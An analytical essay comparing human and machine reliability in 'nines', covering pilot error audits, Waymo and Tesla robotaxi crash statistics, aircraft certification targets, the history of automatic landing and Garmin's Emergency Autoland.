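Pilots have almost no nines if one counts flights without an error, and seven if one counts flights without a fatal crash. At three errors a flight, there are about 30 million errors for each fatal crash, so about 7.5 nines separate an error from a fatal crash. Four in five errors never lead directly to an undesired state, which accounts for 0.7 of those nines. The other 6.8 come after the aircraft is already in one. The crash figure is rough, but if it were wrong by a factor of three, the total would change by only half a nine. Excluding crashes that began with a mechanical fault rather than a crew error would raise the number of errors per crash.

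The error count is less certain, because it depends on the airline and on what its rules treat as an error. *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) describes IranAir's first such audit, in 2009, which found errors on 94% of flights and as many as 20 on one. Errors also cluster. If they had occurred at random, an average of three a flight would have left only 5% of flights without any, but 20% had none. Some crews or routes evidently had many more errors than others, or some observers recorded many more, so even the errors on a single flight are not independent.

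### Where the other nines come from

No one has divided these 7.5 nines exactly among the pilots, their colleagues, the equipment and the margins built into flying, but the audit offers clues about each. Crews failed to notice, or noticed and did not respond to, about 45% of their errors. Since they mismanaged only 25%, at least a fifth of all errors had no consequences even though nobody responded to them, because the procedures and the aircraft left enough margin for error.

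Landings show that slack more clearly. About 5% of flights in the audit had an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is outside the limits set for a safe landing. Crews are supposed to climb away and try again, but only 5% of these crews did. The rest, about one in 21 of all flights, landed anyway. Even if every fatal crash in the world came from such a landing, only one in 475,000 of these landings would be fatal. That is 5.7 nines of reliability without the prescribed second attempt, and it must come from late corrections, long runways, sturdy aircraft and luck.

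Other nines come from colleagues and training. Merritt and Klinect found that crews who monitored and cross-checked each other well usually made fewer errors and mismanaged fewer of them. This is a correlation, and good pilots may both monitor well and make fewer errors. After training every pilot to manage errors, Continental Airlines reported 70% fewer approaches outside the limits in its 2000 audit than in its 1996 audit. There was no comparison group, but if the training caused the whole fall, it added about half a nine. Equipment also helps, such as a collision-avoidance system that warns the crew of an aircraft they have not seen.

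Even the error rate depends partly on the surroundings. Swain and Guttmann argue that the design of the work, such as a confusing panel or a badly written procedure, is the main cause of most errors in a nuclear plant. They estimate that an operator choosing among identical switches picks the wrong one about three times in 1,000. Grouping the switches by function would cut that rate by a factor of three, and drawing clear lines on the panel to show how the parts connect would halve it again. Together, these changes would improve the same operator's reliability by 0.8 of a nine.

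Driving has a similar chain. In 2021 Americans had 5.25 million crashes, by Gizmodo's count, and NHTSA recorded 43,230 deaths, or one for every 120 crashes. Based on the 1965 count of errors, there are eight or so nines between a driver's error and a death. Of these, 2.1 come after the crash, from seatbelts, airbags, low speeds, ambulances and anything else that helps people survive. The other 6.1 come between the error and the crash.

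A figure of ten nines per decision therefore overstates how reliable the driver's individual decisions are, because it also depends on the road, the car, other drivers and the driver's own second and third attempts. An engineer who made it the target for a vision system would be requiring one component to match the reliability of all of these together. Someone could just as easily make the opposite mistake by comparing a person's error rate of 1 in 100 with a model's 1 in 1,000 and concluding that the model is ten times safer, without knowing what happens after either of them errs.

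### Can a machine inherit them?

If so many of the nines come from the surrounding system, a machine that replaces the person might keep them. A crash barrier stops a driverless car as well as any other, and a long runway still leaves room to stop when an autopilot lands too far along it. The human accident rate would then be easier to match than it appears, because the machine would need to supply only the few nines that people supply themselves.

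The argument works best for protection that doesn't depend on who made the error. Many of the other nines depend on somebody noticing the error in time. In Kishani and Asadi's example, a technician replacing a failed disk pulls out a working one by mistake. The data become unavailable, but the technician can restore them by putting the disk back. If the technician has already thrown it away, the data may be lost permanently. In their simulations, spare disks that take over automatically cut the effects of such errors by two orders of magnitude, which adds two nines without requiring the technician to make fewer errors.

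In the cockpit data, how often crews mismanaged an error depended heavily on the kind of error. Procedural errors, such as omitted callouts, made up about half of all errors in the audit but less than a quarter of the mismanaged ones. Errors in handling the aircraft made up a third of all errors and three-quarters of the mismanaged ones. Together, these shares imply that crews mismanaged about 12% of procedural errors and 56% of handling errors. Crews also mismanaged about a third of the errors they made during descent, approach and landing, compared with a fifth of those made in the rest of the flight. A missed callout is easy to notice because a colleague is waiting to hear it, and there is usually time to correct it, whereas a wrong control movement near the ground may not leave enough time. A machine that flew the aircraft but took no part in the talk between pilots would make mostly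 handling errors, so it would get less protection from colleagues catching its errors.

A machine can also correct itself. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) criticizes tests of AI against people for usually allowing only one attempt, although people at work recover from many of their mistakes. In the paper's simplified example, a person fails at a task 5% of the time and fails to recover from 5% of those failures. One chance to recover therefore cuts the final failure rate to 0.25% and doubles the nines from 1.3 to 2.6.

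The sum holds only if recovery fails independently of the original error. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's example of a robot sorting nuclear waste inside a sealed glovebox suggests that the two failures are often linked. Gloveboxes tend to have small or clouded windows. If the robot grasps a sharp object wrongly because its camera could not see the edge, the same camera may not show that the object has pierced the robot's protective sleeve. To recover, the robot needs information about what the task requires, and it must detect the error, identify its cause and have a safe way to respond. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin also want people to be able to point out errors to the robot, because people are good at spotting them. But if the robot raised too many false alarms, people would learn to ignore its warnings.

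How rarely a machine must err depends on how well the safeguards that keep human errors from causing crashes also work on its errors. Human crews make three errors a flight, and one in 30 million of those errors ends in a fatal crash, which is one crash per 10 million flights. If one in a million of a machine's errors ended in a fatal crash, it could make one error every ten flights and still match the crews' record. If its errors were so fast or so hard to detect that one in 1,000 ended in a fatal crash, it could make only one error every 10,000 flights.

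## Do driverless cars now match human drivers?

On the city streets where they operate, Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, has driven enough miles to compare accident rates directly, without estimating how many errors its cars make or how many of those cause harm. Its latest figures, published on September 24 (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

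| Outcome of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, nines per mile | Human drivers, nines per mile | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.29 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.74 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.75 |

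The crash counts are calculated from two numbers Waymo gives for each outcome, the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided. For example, there were 95% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 55, which means 3 crashes instead of 58. Converting from counts is more precise than converting from rates, because a rate rounded to 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015.

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. By the usual 95% interval for a count of three, the gap for serious crashes could be from 0.8 to 2.0 nines, while the gap for all injuries is about 0.7 to 0.8. The count may also omit some serious crashes, since Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that confirms the injury. Two more serious crashes would cut the gap to 1.1 nines. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to show a significant difference.

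### How the human benchmark works

The human figures are estimates of how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and official mileage for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used this method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Data on Waymo's own crashes come from the reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with NHTSA.

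Waymo's lead over human drivers depends heavily on where the two are compared. Its rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Mostly because the benchmarks differ, Waymo leads by a full nine in San Francisco but by less than half a nine in Los Angeles. Weighting the benchmark by area is fair in principle, since dense districts have more crashes per mile and robotaxis spend much of their time there. The mileage data do not allow a similar adjustment for time of day, which probably biases the comparison against Waymo if its cars drive more late at night, when crash rates are higher.

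NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo multiplies the human injury benchmark by about 1.5. Without this correction, Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82%, and the gap would shrink from 0.75 to 0.58 nines. The correction favours Waymo if reporting is better in its cities than in the country as a whole. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious-injury and airbag crashes, which favours the human drivers because they probably leave some of those crashes unreported too.

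The figures for driverless cars and human drivers both include crashes that were someone else's fault, and both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by miles, as the Jalopnik article did, makes the average driver look about a quarter of a nine safer than counting crashed vehicles does.

Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that the Waymo was empty in 31 of 64 driverless crashes. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others, there would have been about 40% more injury crashes, narrowing the gap in nines by 0.14. Airbags fire whether or not anyone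 is in the car, and the airbag figures show the same 82% reduction without any correction for unreported crashes.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, and say the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo says this braking halves only the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, which are about a quarter of the total. It would therefore prevent about one crash in eight, a gain of 0.06 nines. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain about 0.1 of a nine. Whether a machine should have to beat the average driver or an attentive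 one is a separate question.

### An independent count

To account for unreported crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, removed any automated-vehicle crash that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of raising the human count. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 and kept 159, of which 79 were doubtful. In 64 of the 159, the vehicle was a Waymo with no driver.

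Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, again leaving out freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, a gap of 0.5 nines. The statistical uncertainty is modest (60% to 75% lower), but the result depends more on the judgement about which crashes people would report. For 39 of the 64 Waymo crashes, it was doubtful whether people would have reported them. Counting only the 25 clear ones would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate, a gap of 0.9 nines.

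Teoh and colleagues found a rate of injury crashes 81% lower than human drivers', almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The two studies treat unreported crashes in opposite ways and cover different periods, so the 32% correction probably did not produce Waymo's result. Teoh's study is not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its crashes.

The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's summary of the study, lists crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher according to the paper, but Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with the 1.9 predicted from the human rate.

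In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars, which mostly stayed in the city itself, with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of the 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.5 in that difference, and much of the rest presumably comes from Waymo's focus on denser streets. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes, or 0.6 nines.

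### Whose errors cause the crashes?

Most of Waymo's remaining crashes begin with someone else's error. Rear-end crashes show this. In a rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis for NHTSA, counted rear-end crashes of automated vehicles from all companies. Vehicles without a safety driver were struck 256 times and struck another vehicle 6 times.

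The IIHS data contain no evidence that driverless cars cause these collisions by braking unexpectedly more often than human drivers do. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other cars ran into them from behind 40% less often, although the second difference could be due to chance.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor to 5 of its 64 crashes and possibly to 5 more, or 0.1 to 0.2 crashes per million miles. If every crash has one main contributor, then at 1.8 vehicles per crash, 56% of crashed vehicles are the main contributor, which gives human drivers roughly 2.3 such crashes per million miles. Waymo's lead over human drivers is therefore 1.1 to 1.4 nines for crashes that the car mainly caused, compared with 0.5 for all crashes. Preventing more of the crashes that Waymo's cars mainly cause would barely change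 the overall figure, since preventing all 5 to 10 would have raised it by less than 0.1 nines.

Reviews by the newsletter Understanding AI support the same conclusion. From mid-February to mid-August 2025, Waymo's cars were in 45 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. Driving errors played a part in 41, and other people were mostly or entirely at fault in 37 of those. In the remaining four crashes, nobody made a driving error. A front wheel came off a Waymo in one, and a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter in the other three. Replacing the driver does not remove these risks, and in the door crashes a taxi driver might have told the passenger to wait.

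Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers another 78 crashes of the same severity, through mid-March 2026, over what was probably more than 100 million miles. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. Fault was mixed or unclear in four. In one of these, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour. The company said a person could not have stopped as quickly. However, a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. Both reviews relied on Waymo's own crash reports, and the other people involved might have described some crashes differently.

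Drivers can avoid some crashes that would be someone else's fault. If Waymo's cars never caused a crash but were hit as often as other cars, their two-car crashes would fall by about half. Their rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 48%, and a car waiting at a light can do little about the driver behind it. At intersections, however, injury crashes between vehicles fell by 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. For the drop to be that large, the cars must also be avoiding most of the crashes that other drivers start there, perhaps by seeing a car running a red light in time to brake.

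Waymo's own errors mostly involve stopping in the wrong place or for too long, although stopping is usually the safe response to uncertainty. In October 2025, a routing error sent one of its cars onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. After a little over two minutes, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In another case, a teenager in Arizona climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

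Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as the one that sent the truck over the railing. Police data also leave out uninvolved vehicles, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but it favors a driver whose typical error is to block the road. The effect is small so far, since Understanding AI found only two such crashes among the 78. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly in the Infobae article that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

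### Other robotaxis

No other operator has a record that supports the same comparison. US companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and crash rates can't be calculated without both. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that took its driverless cars off the road in 2023, but could not say whether that was many or few. They could compare fault, and found that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance. Amazon's Zoox had ten police-reportable crashes in the same data, none of them recorded as driverless, and had no published mileage.

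In China, Apollo Go says it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Understanding AI cites a Berkeley professor who says censors remove posts about robotaxi crashes. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The failure put a whole city's fleet in danger at once, but it could have little effect on an average crash rate over 118 million miles.

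Tesla publishes mileage, but with less detail. Its early robotaxis in Austin, which carried safety monitors, had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles (Fortune, 2026), or about 17.5 per million miles. The human rate is 4.06 per million, but Tesla's count includes contacts too minor for most people to report. If 22% of the 14 crashes were serious enough to report, the share that Teoh and colleagues found for other automated vehicles, Tesla's rate would have been 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate. Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so outside researchers can't check whether that share applies.

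Since then, Tesla has removed the monitors from part of its fleet. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes the company's October 2026 safety report, which covers 3.1 million miles with no employee on board and lists no injuries or airbag deployments. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, zero injury crashes supports a rate at least 67% below the human one, an improvement of about half a nine.

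Tesla's count of zero injury crashes depends on its rule of counting only collisions in which its robotaxi made the first contact. The rule leaves out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo includes such secondary crashes, which make up 23 of its 183 injury crashes. If Tesla included the omitted crash, it would have one against 9.1 expected, and the upper end of the 95% interval would be only 39% below the human benchmark, or 0.2 nines. Even that rate would be better than the average driver's, if Tesla's estimate of the human rate is sound.

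It would also be a result about slow driving. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 crash reports from Tesla's robotaxi service, none of them on a highway. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour, and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). The car clearly caused some of the crashes. In one, a two-seat Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge, across a sidewalk and off a curb. The fleet has also driven only 113,000 miles in rain. At Tesla's estimate of the human rate, people would have had about 0.3 injury crashes over that distance.

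Driverless mileage is growing quickly, but the newest figure doesn't help show whether the cars match human drivers. On December 2, 2026, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving. It probably does, because the driverless counter stood at 3.6 million miles on October 25 and was gaining about half a million a week, which would have brought it to roughly 6.5 million by the announcement.

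### The judgement of 2022

Vance estimated that AI was about five orders of magnitude less reliable than human drivers. Waymo's cars are now more reliable than human drivers on the streets where they operate, by about three quarters of a nine for injury crashes and probably more for serious ones. Assuming, as Vance does, 100 decisions a mile, Waymo's reliability in avoiding serious injury or death is 10.0 nines per decision, compared with 8.7 for human drivers on similar streets.

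These figures don't show that AI gained more than five nines in four years, because they measure different things. The figure of 4.5 nines that Vance quoted for the best system of 2022 is for a story-writing model and was measured per sentence. The 10.0 is for a whole service, including its sensors, its software, its choice of streets and the remote staff whom the cars can consult. Nobody could have measured the gap at the time either. By the end of 2022, Waymo's cars had driven fewer than a million miles without a driver. Average drivers would have had about 0.2 serious crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record would have shown almost nothing.

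People also drive in places where Waymo has no comparable record. Its five cities have no significant snowfall, and its comparison covers only surface streets. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways, which have been harder for Waymo to add. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data* (2026), an Arizona news article. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) had already provided the first human crash rates specific to freeways, so a comparison will be possible once driverless cars have driven enough miles there.

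## How many nines does flying demand?

From 2021 to 2025, airliners had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. That is 6.7 nines per flight, close to the 7.0 in Vance's rough estimate. From 2012 to 2016 the rate was one per 3.5 million flights, so reliability rose by 0.2 nines in about nine years.

Certification targets for aircraft are stated per flight hour rather than per flight. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 33.1 million flights and 78.3 million flight hours for large jets in 2025, an average of 2.4 hours a flight. At that average, IATA's rate is about one fatal accident per 13 million hours, or 7.1 nines per hour. The true figure is probably a little lower, because IATA also counts turboprops, which tend to fly shorter trips.

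### The record of airline crews

Counts of fatal accidents in 2025 range from 3 to 11. Boeing's count of 3 is the lowest partly because it covers only large jets and excludes those built in China and the former Soviet Union. It also leaves out the year's deadliest crash, Air India Flight 171, because the cause was still officially undetermined. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 4. IATA counted 8. *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (Learmount, 2026) gives 11, the total from a yearly review Learmount compiles for the magazine *Flight International*.

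| Source and period | Fatal accidents | Flights | One fatal accident per | Nines per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2025 | 3 | 33.1 million | 11.0 million flights | 7.0 |
| Boeing, 2025, adding Air India 171 | 4 | 33.1 million | 8.3 million flights | 6.9 |
| ICAO, 2025 | 4 | 38 million | 9.5 million flights | 7.0 |
| IATA, 2025 | 8 | 38.7 million | 4.8 million flights | 6.7 |
| IATA, 2023 | 1 | 36.1 million | 36.1 million flights | 7.6 |

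A single year is a poor benchmark. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 1 fatal accident in 2023, 7 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. Annual reliability therefore fell by nearly one nine in two years, probably more because of luck than any change in how well pilots flew. ICAO's count fell from 10 to 4 between 2024 and 2025, while IATA's rose.

Safety also varies by airline and type of aircraft. IATA's fatality risk weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. Over five years, it was 0.12 per million flights worldwide (6.9 nines per flight) and 0.03 for IATA's member airlines (7.5 nines). It was 0.04 for jets and 0.77 for turboprops, a gap of 1.3 nines. Pilots explain only part of these differences, since airlines also differ in their aircraft, maintenance and airports. But a machine that replaced the crews of a major airline would have to match that airline's safety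 record, which is much better than the world average.

IATA lists contributing factors for all 51 accidents of 2025, most of which killed nobody, but does not publish the share of fatal accidents to which crews contributed. It found problems with the crew's response and awareness of the situation in 25% of the 51 accidents, errors in manual handling in 24%, and departures from standard procedures in 20%. An accident can involve more than one of these, so at least one played a part in between 25% and 69% of accidents. If the same holds for fatal accidents, crews contribute to one fatal accident every 19 to 53 million flight hours, which is 7.3 to 7.7 nines per hour.

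That range leaves out the accidents that crews prevent. Learmount notes that most flights don't go exactly as planned and that pilots often have to step in. A machine that never made a pilot's mistakes could still have a worse safety record than pilots if it couldn't handle a failed engine or a blocked runway.

Learmount writes that one of the pilots in the Air India crash shut off the fuel to both engines seconds after take-off, and that investigators had yet to decide whether this was a mistake or deliberate. Boeing's rules exclude sabotage and other hostile acts, so if investigators decide it was deliberate, Boeing could keep the crash out of its count permanently.

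### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aircraft designers work to a stricter target than any of these. An equipment failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or nine nines per hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how manufacturers can show they comply with the US rule behind this target.

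The one-per-billion figure starts from past records, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, as the training company Sassofia (2024) explains. About a tenth of those accidents began with a fault in the aircraft's systems, which gives one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that, but nobody could check such a total without analysing all the aircraft's systems together. The European advisory text *AMJ25.1309 Change15* therefore "arbitrarily" assumes that an aircraft has about 100 potential failures of this severity. Dividing the total equally among them allows each one occurrence per billion hours.

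Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, derives the same figure from a different accident record. He puts the 1970s accident rate at four per million hours from all causes, and a tenth of that, four per 10 million, from systems. Regulators then tightened the systems figure to one per 10 million to improve safety. By his account, the target requires 0.6 nines more than past aircraft achieved, whereas the advisory text implies no improvement.

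The assumption of 100 potential failures affects the number of nines required more than the choice of accident record does. For the same overall accident rate, each failure would need ten nines if there were 1,000 of them, and eight if there were ten. Aircraft seem to do better than the target requires. A hundred failures, each happening at its maximum allowed rate, would cause one serious accident per 10 million hours, but fatal accidents from all causes now happen only about once in 13 million hours. Either there are fewer than 100 such failures or most of them happen far less often than the limit allows.

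The target applies to each failure condition, meaning a particular way equipment can fail and the effect on the aircraft. It was never a standard for everything a pilot does. The FAA exempts cabin evacuation equipment from the target because evacuations depend on too many factors for anyone to calculate a probability, and it accepts specific design features or reliability tests instead. Much of a pilot's work is just as hard to reduce to a calculation.

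The number could therefore set a very high bar or a low one for an automated pilot, depending on how a regulator counted failure conditions. If "the automated pilot makes a fatal error" were one condition, the machine would need nine nines per hour, which is roughly 20 to 50 times safer than crews by the estimate above. If the regulator divided the job into 100 conditions and allowed each a one-in-a-billion chance per hour, the machine would be allowed a fatal accident every 10 million hours, which is two to five times worse than crews.

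The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so a low probability of failure is not enough. A manufacturer could not give one computer sole control of an airliner, even if calculations showed that the computer would almost never break down.

### The first machine to land an airliner

Automatic landing brought this way of thinking into aviation. Vincent explains that before the 1960s, regulators mostly prescribed particular designs. One early code required guards on chain sprockets to stop the chain jamming. Automatic landing had too many connected parts for such rules, so regulators set a level of safety and left designers to prove they had met it.

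Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit began work on automatic landing in 1945. Its main difficulty, according to Ferrier's *Blind Faith* (2024), was that the radio beams guiding aircraft to the runway became inaccurate below about 200 feet. The unit's system followed the beams down to that height, then stopped using them and held the aircraft's attitude and speed. At 70 feet it reduced power and raised the nose, and just before touchdown it removed any correction for crosswind. The unit demonstrated the system on a small airliner in 1950.

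Those early systems had a single channel, so one fault could cause a crash. That was acceptable in military aircraft but not with passengers on board. For the Trident airliner, Smiths Industries built a system with three channels that compared their outputs and disconnected any channel that disagreed with the other two. Another company was to supply a two-channel system for the VC10, but the order was cancelled. If two channels disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong.

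Accounts of the project often give the permitted risk as one fatal accident in 10 million landings, though Ferrier's history does not confirm this figure. Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* classes 20 of 129 fatal accidents to large Western jets between 1990 and 2002 as landing accidents. If the share was similar in 1969, pilots had up to one fatal landing accident in 1.3 million landings. With the 35% share in Boeing's more recent data, the rate would be up to one in 570,000. A limit of one in 10 million would therefore have required the machine to be about one nine safer than the pilots it replaced.

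Airliners have since passed that mark. Taking 35% of IATA's current rate gives one fatal landing accident per 16 million flights, counting manual and automatic landings together.

Regulators approved automatic landing in stages, before it was good enough for every landing. At each stage, the pilot could leave the decision to land until the aircraft was lower. In the first stage the pilot must see the runway by 200 feet, and in the last there is no minimum height or visibility. In the mid-1960s, a Trident flying between Paris and London made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight. Regulators approved landings in zero visibility only in 1979, after engineers had analysed many thousands of landings.

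The early system sometimes landed hard, which a limit on fatal accidents would not rule out. In the 1970s inspectors found fatigue cracks in the wings of some Tridents, and the airline scrapped the affected aircraft because repairs would have cost too much.

The FAA at first preferred to keep the pilot flying, with a cockpit screen that showed the outline of the runway. The British unit had considered and rejected this idea because it would give the pilot more work and too little information. After three months of trials in Britain with one of its own aircraft, the FAA accepted that the fully automatic system was safe, but it kept developing its alternative for some time.

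At airports with suitable equipment, automatic landing replaced the pilot in one short task with an unusually clear measure of success. Landing was worth automating, since Boeing estimates that it takes up 1% of the time on a typical flight but accounts for 35% of fatal accidents.

### An emergency system with a lower bar

Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, sells an automatic landing system that does not have to meet the airliner standard. Its Emergency Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with one button, and in some cases it starts by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

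Airliner landing systems for very low visibility need two or three sets of autopilots, altimeters and navigation equipment. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told the aviation news outlet The Air Current that meeting the one-in-a-billion standard would have put Garmin's automatic landing system out of reach of many small aircraft. Garmin argued that a flight whose pilot has collapsed will probably crash without the system. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, broadly agreed to relax some requirements, though neither Garmin nor the FAA will say which. Garmin began flight tests in 2014, made its first fully automatic landing in 2016 and received its first approval in 2020.

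The argument is sound as long as nobody on board can fly. A system that fails on one landing in 100 would save 99 of every 100 aircraft that would otherwise almost certainly crash. But if the pilots are fit and would fail to land safely in only one of every 1,000 such emergencies, relying on the system would make a crash ten times more likely, unless they noticed the failure and took over in time.

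Autoland's first real use, on December 20, 2025, was of the second kind. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. It announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. Their company says they left the system on because the situation was complex, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

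The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated, although a pilot in command may break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. Garmin had given little thought to what a conscious pilot would need. One of the pilots said over the radio that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and another voice added that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The system cannot abandon a landing and try again, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust it, but the manual does not mention this.

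The landing is very weak evidence of reliability. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one success in one attempt rules out only a failure probability above 95%, so the case for Autoland still rests on Garmin's tests and analysis. The landing did show that the assumption behind the lower requirement can fail the first time someone uses the system. Vincent had warned four years earlier that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment hold throughout an aircraft's working life. Garmin says it is now revisiting some of its assumptions, and the FAA has opened an investigation.

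### Flying with one pilot in the cruise

Cruise takes up 57% of flight time but accounts for only 10% of fatal accidents, and a minute of landing is about 200 times as dangerous as a minute of cruise. These figures make cruise look like the easiest part of a flight to hand over, so an airline might let one pilot rest while the other watches the instruments. But the figures come from flights with two pilots at the controls, and they don't show how much of the safety of cruise the second pilot provides.

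A second pilot protects against some emergencies much better than others. If one pilot has a heart attack, the other can land. But loss of cabin pressure can disable both, which is called a common-cause failure. In 1999 it disabled both pilots of a Learjet, which flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. That accident inspired Garmin's system.

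Automatic landing would have to be more reliable if it replaced the second pilot. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million hours. If the only backup is a system that fails once in 100 emergencies, an aircraft will crash for this reason once in 100 million hours. To meet the one-in-a-billion limit, the system would need three nines of reliability per emergency instead of two. It would also have to recognise when a pilot is confused or asleep.

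Taking people out of a task can make it safer. Anna Dietrich, a certification specialist quoted by The Air Current, argues that automating every part of a function removes the errors that arise between person and machine. In 1992, an Airbus crash killed 87 people, probably because the autopilot was in the wrong mode and the crew's command did not do what they expected. Fully automatic engine controls already manage fuel and power better than a person could.

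IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, advises that an AI system "should only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome", and should show how it chose them and how confident it is (quoted by Learmount). The federation represents people whose jobs are at stake, but its advice would also make certification easier, because a bad suggestion that a pilot can reject is less serious than a bad control movement.

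### Why learned software fits the rules badly

Automatic landing used conventional engineering, in which people decide what the system should do in each situation. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) identifies two differences between machine learning and conventional software that make certification harder. Learning is statistical, whereas conventional software is essentially deterministic, and a learned component's behaviour depends mainly on its training data instead of on written instructions. An inspector can compare an instruction with the requirement it is supposed to meet, but the millions of numbers inside a neural network have no such requirements attached.

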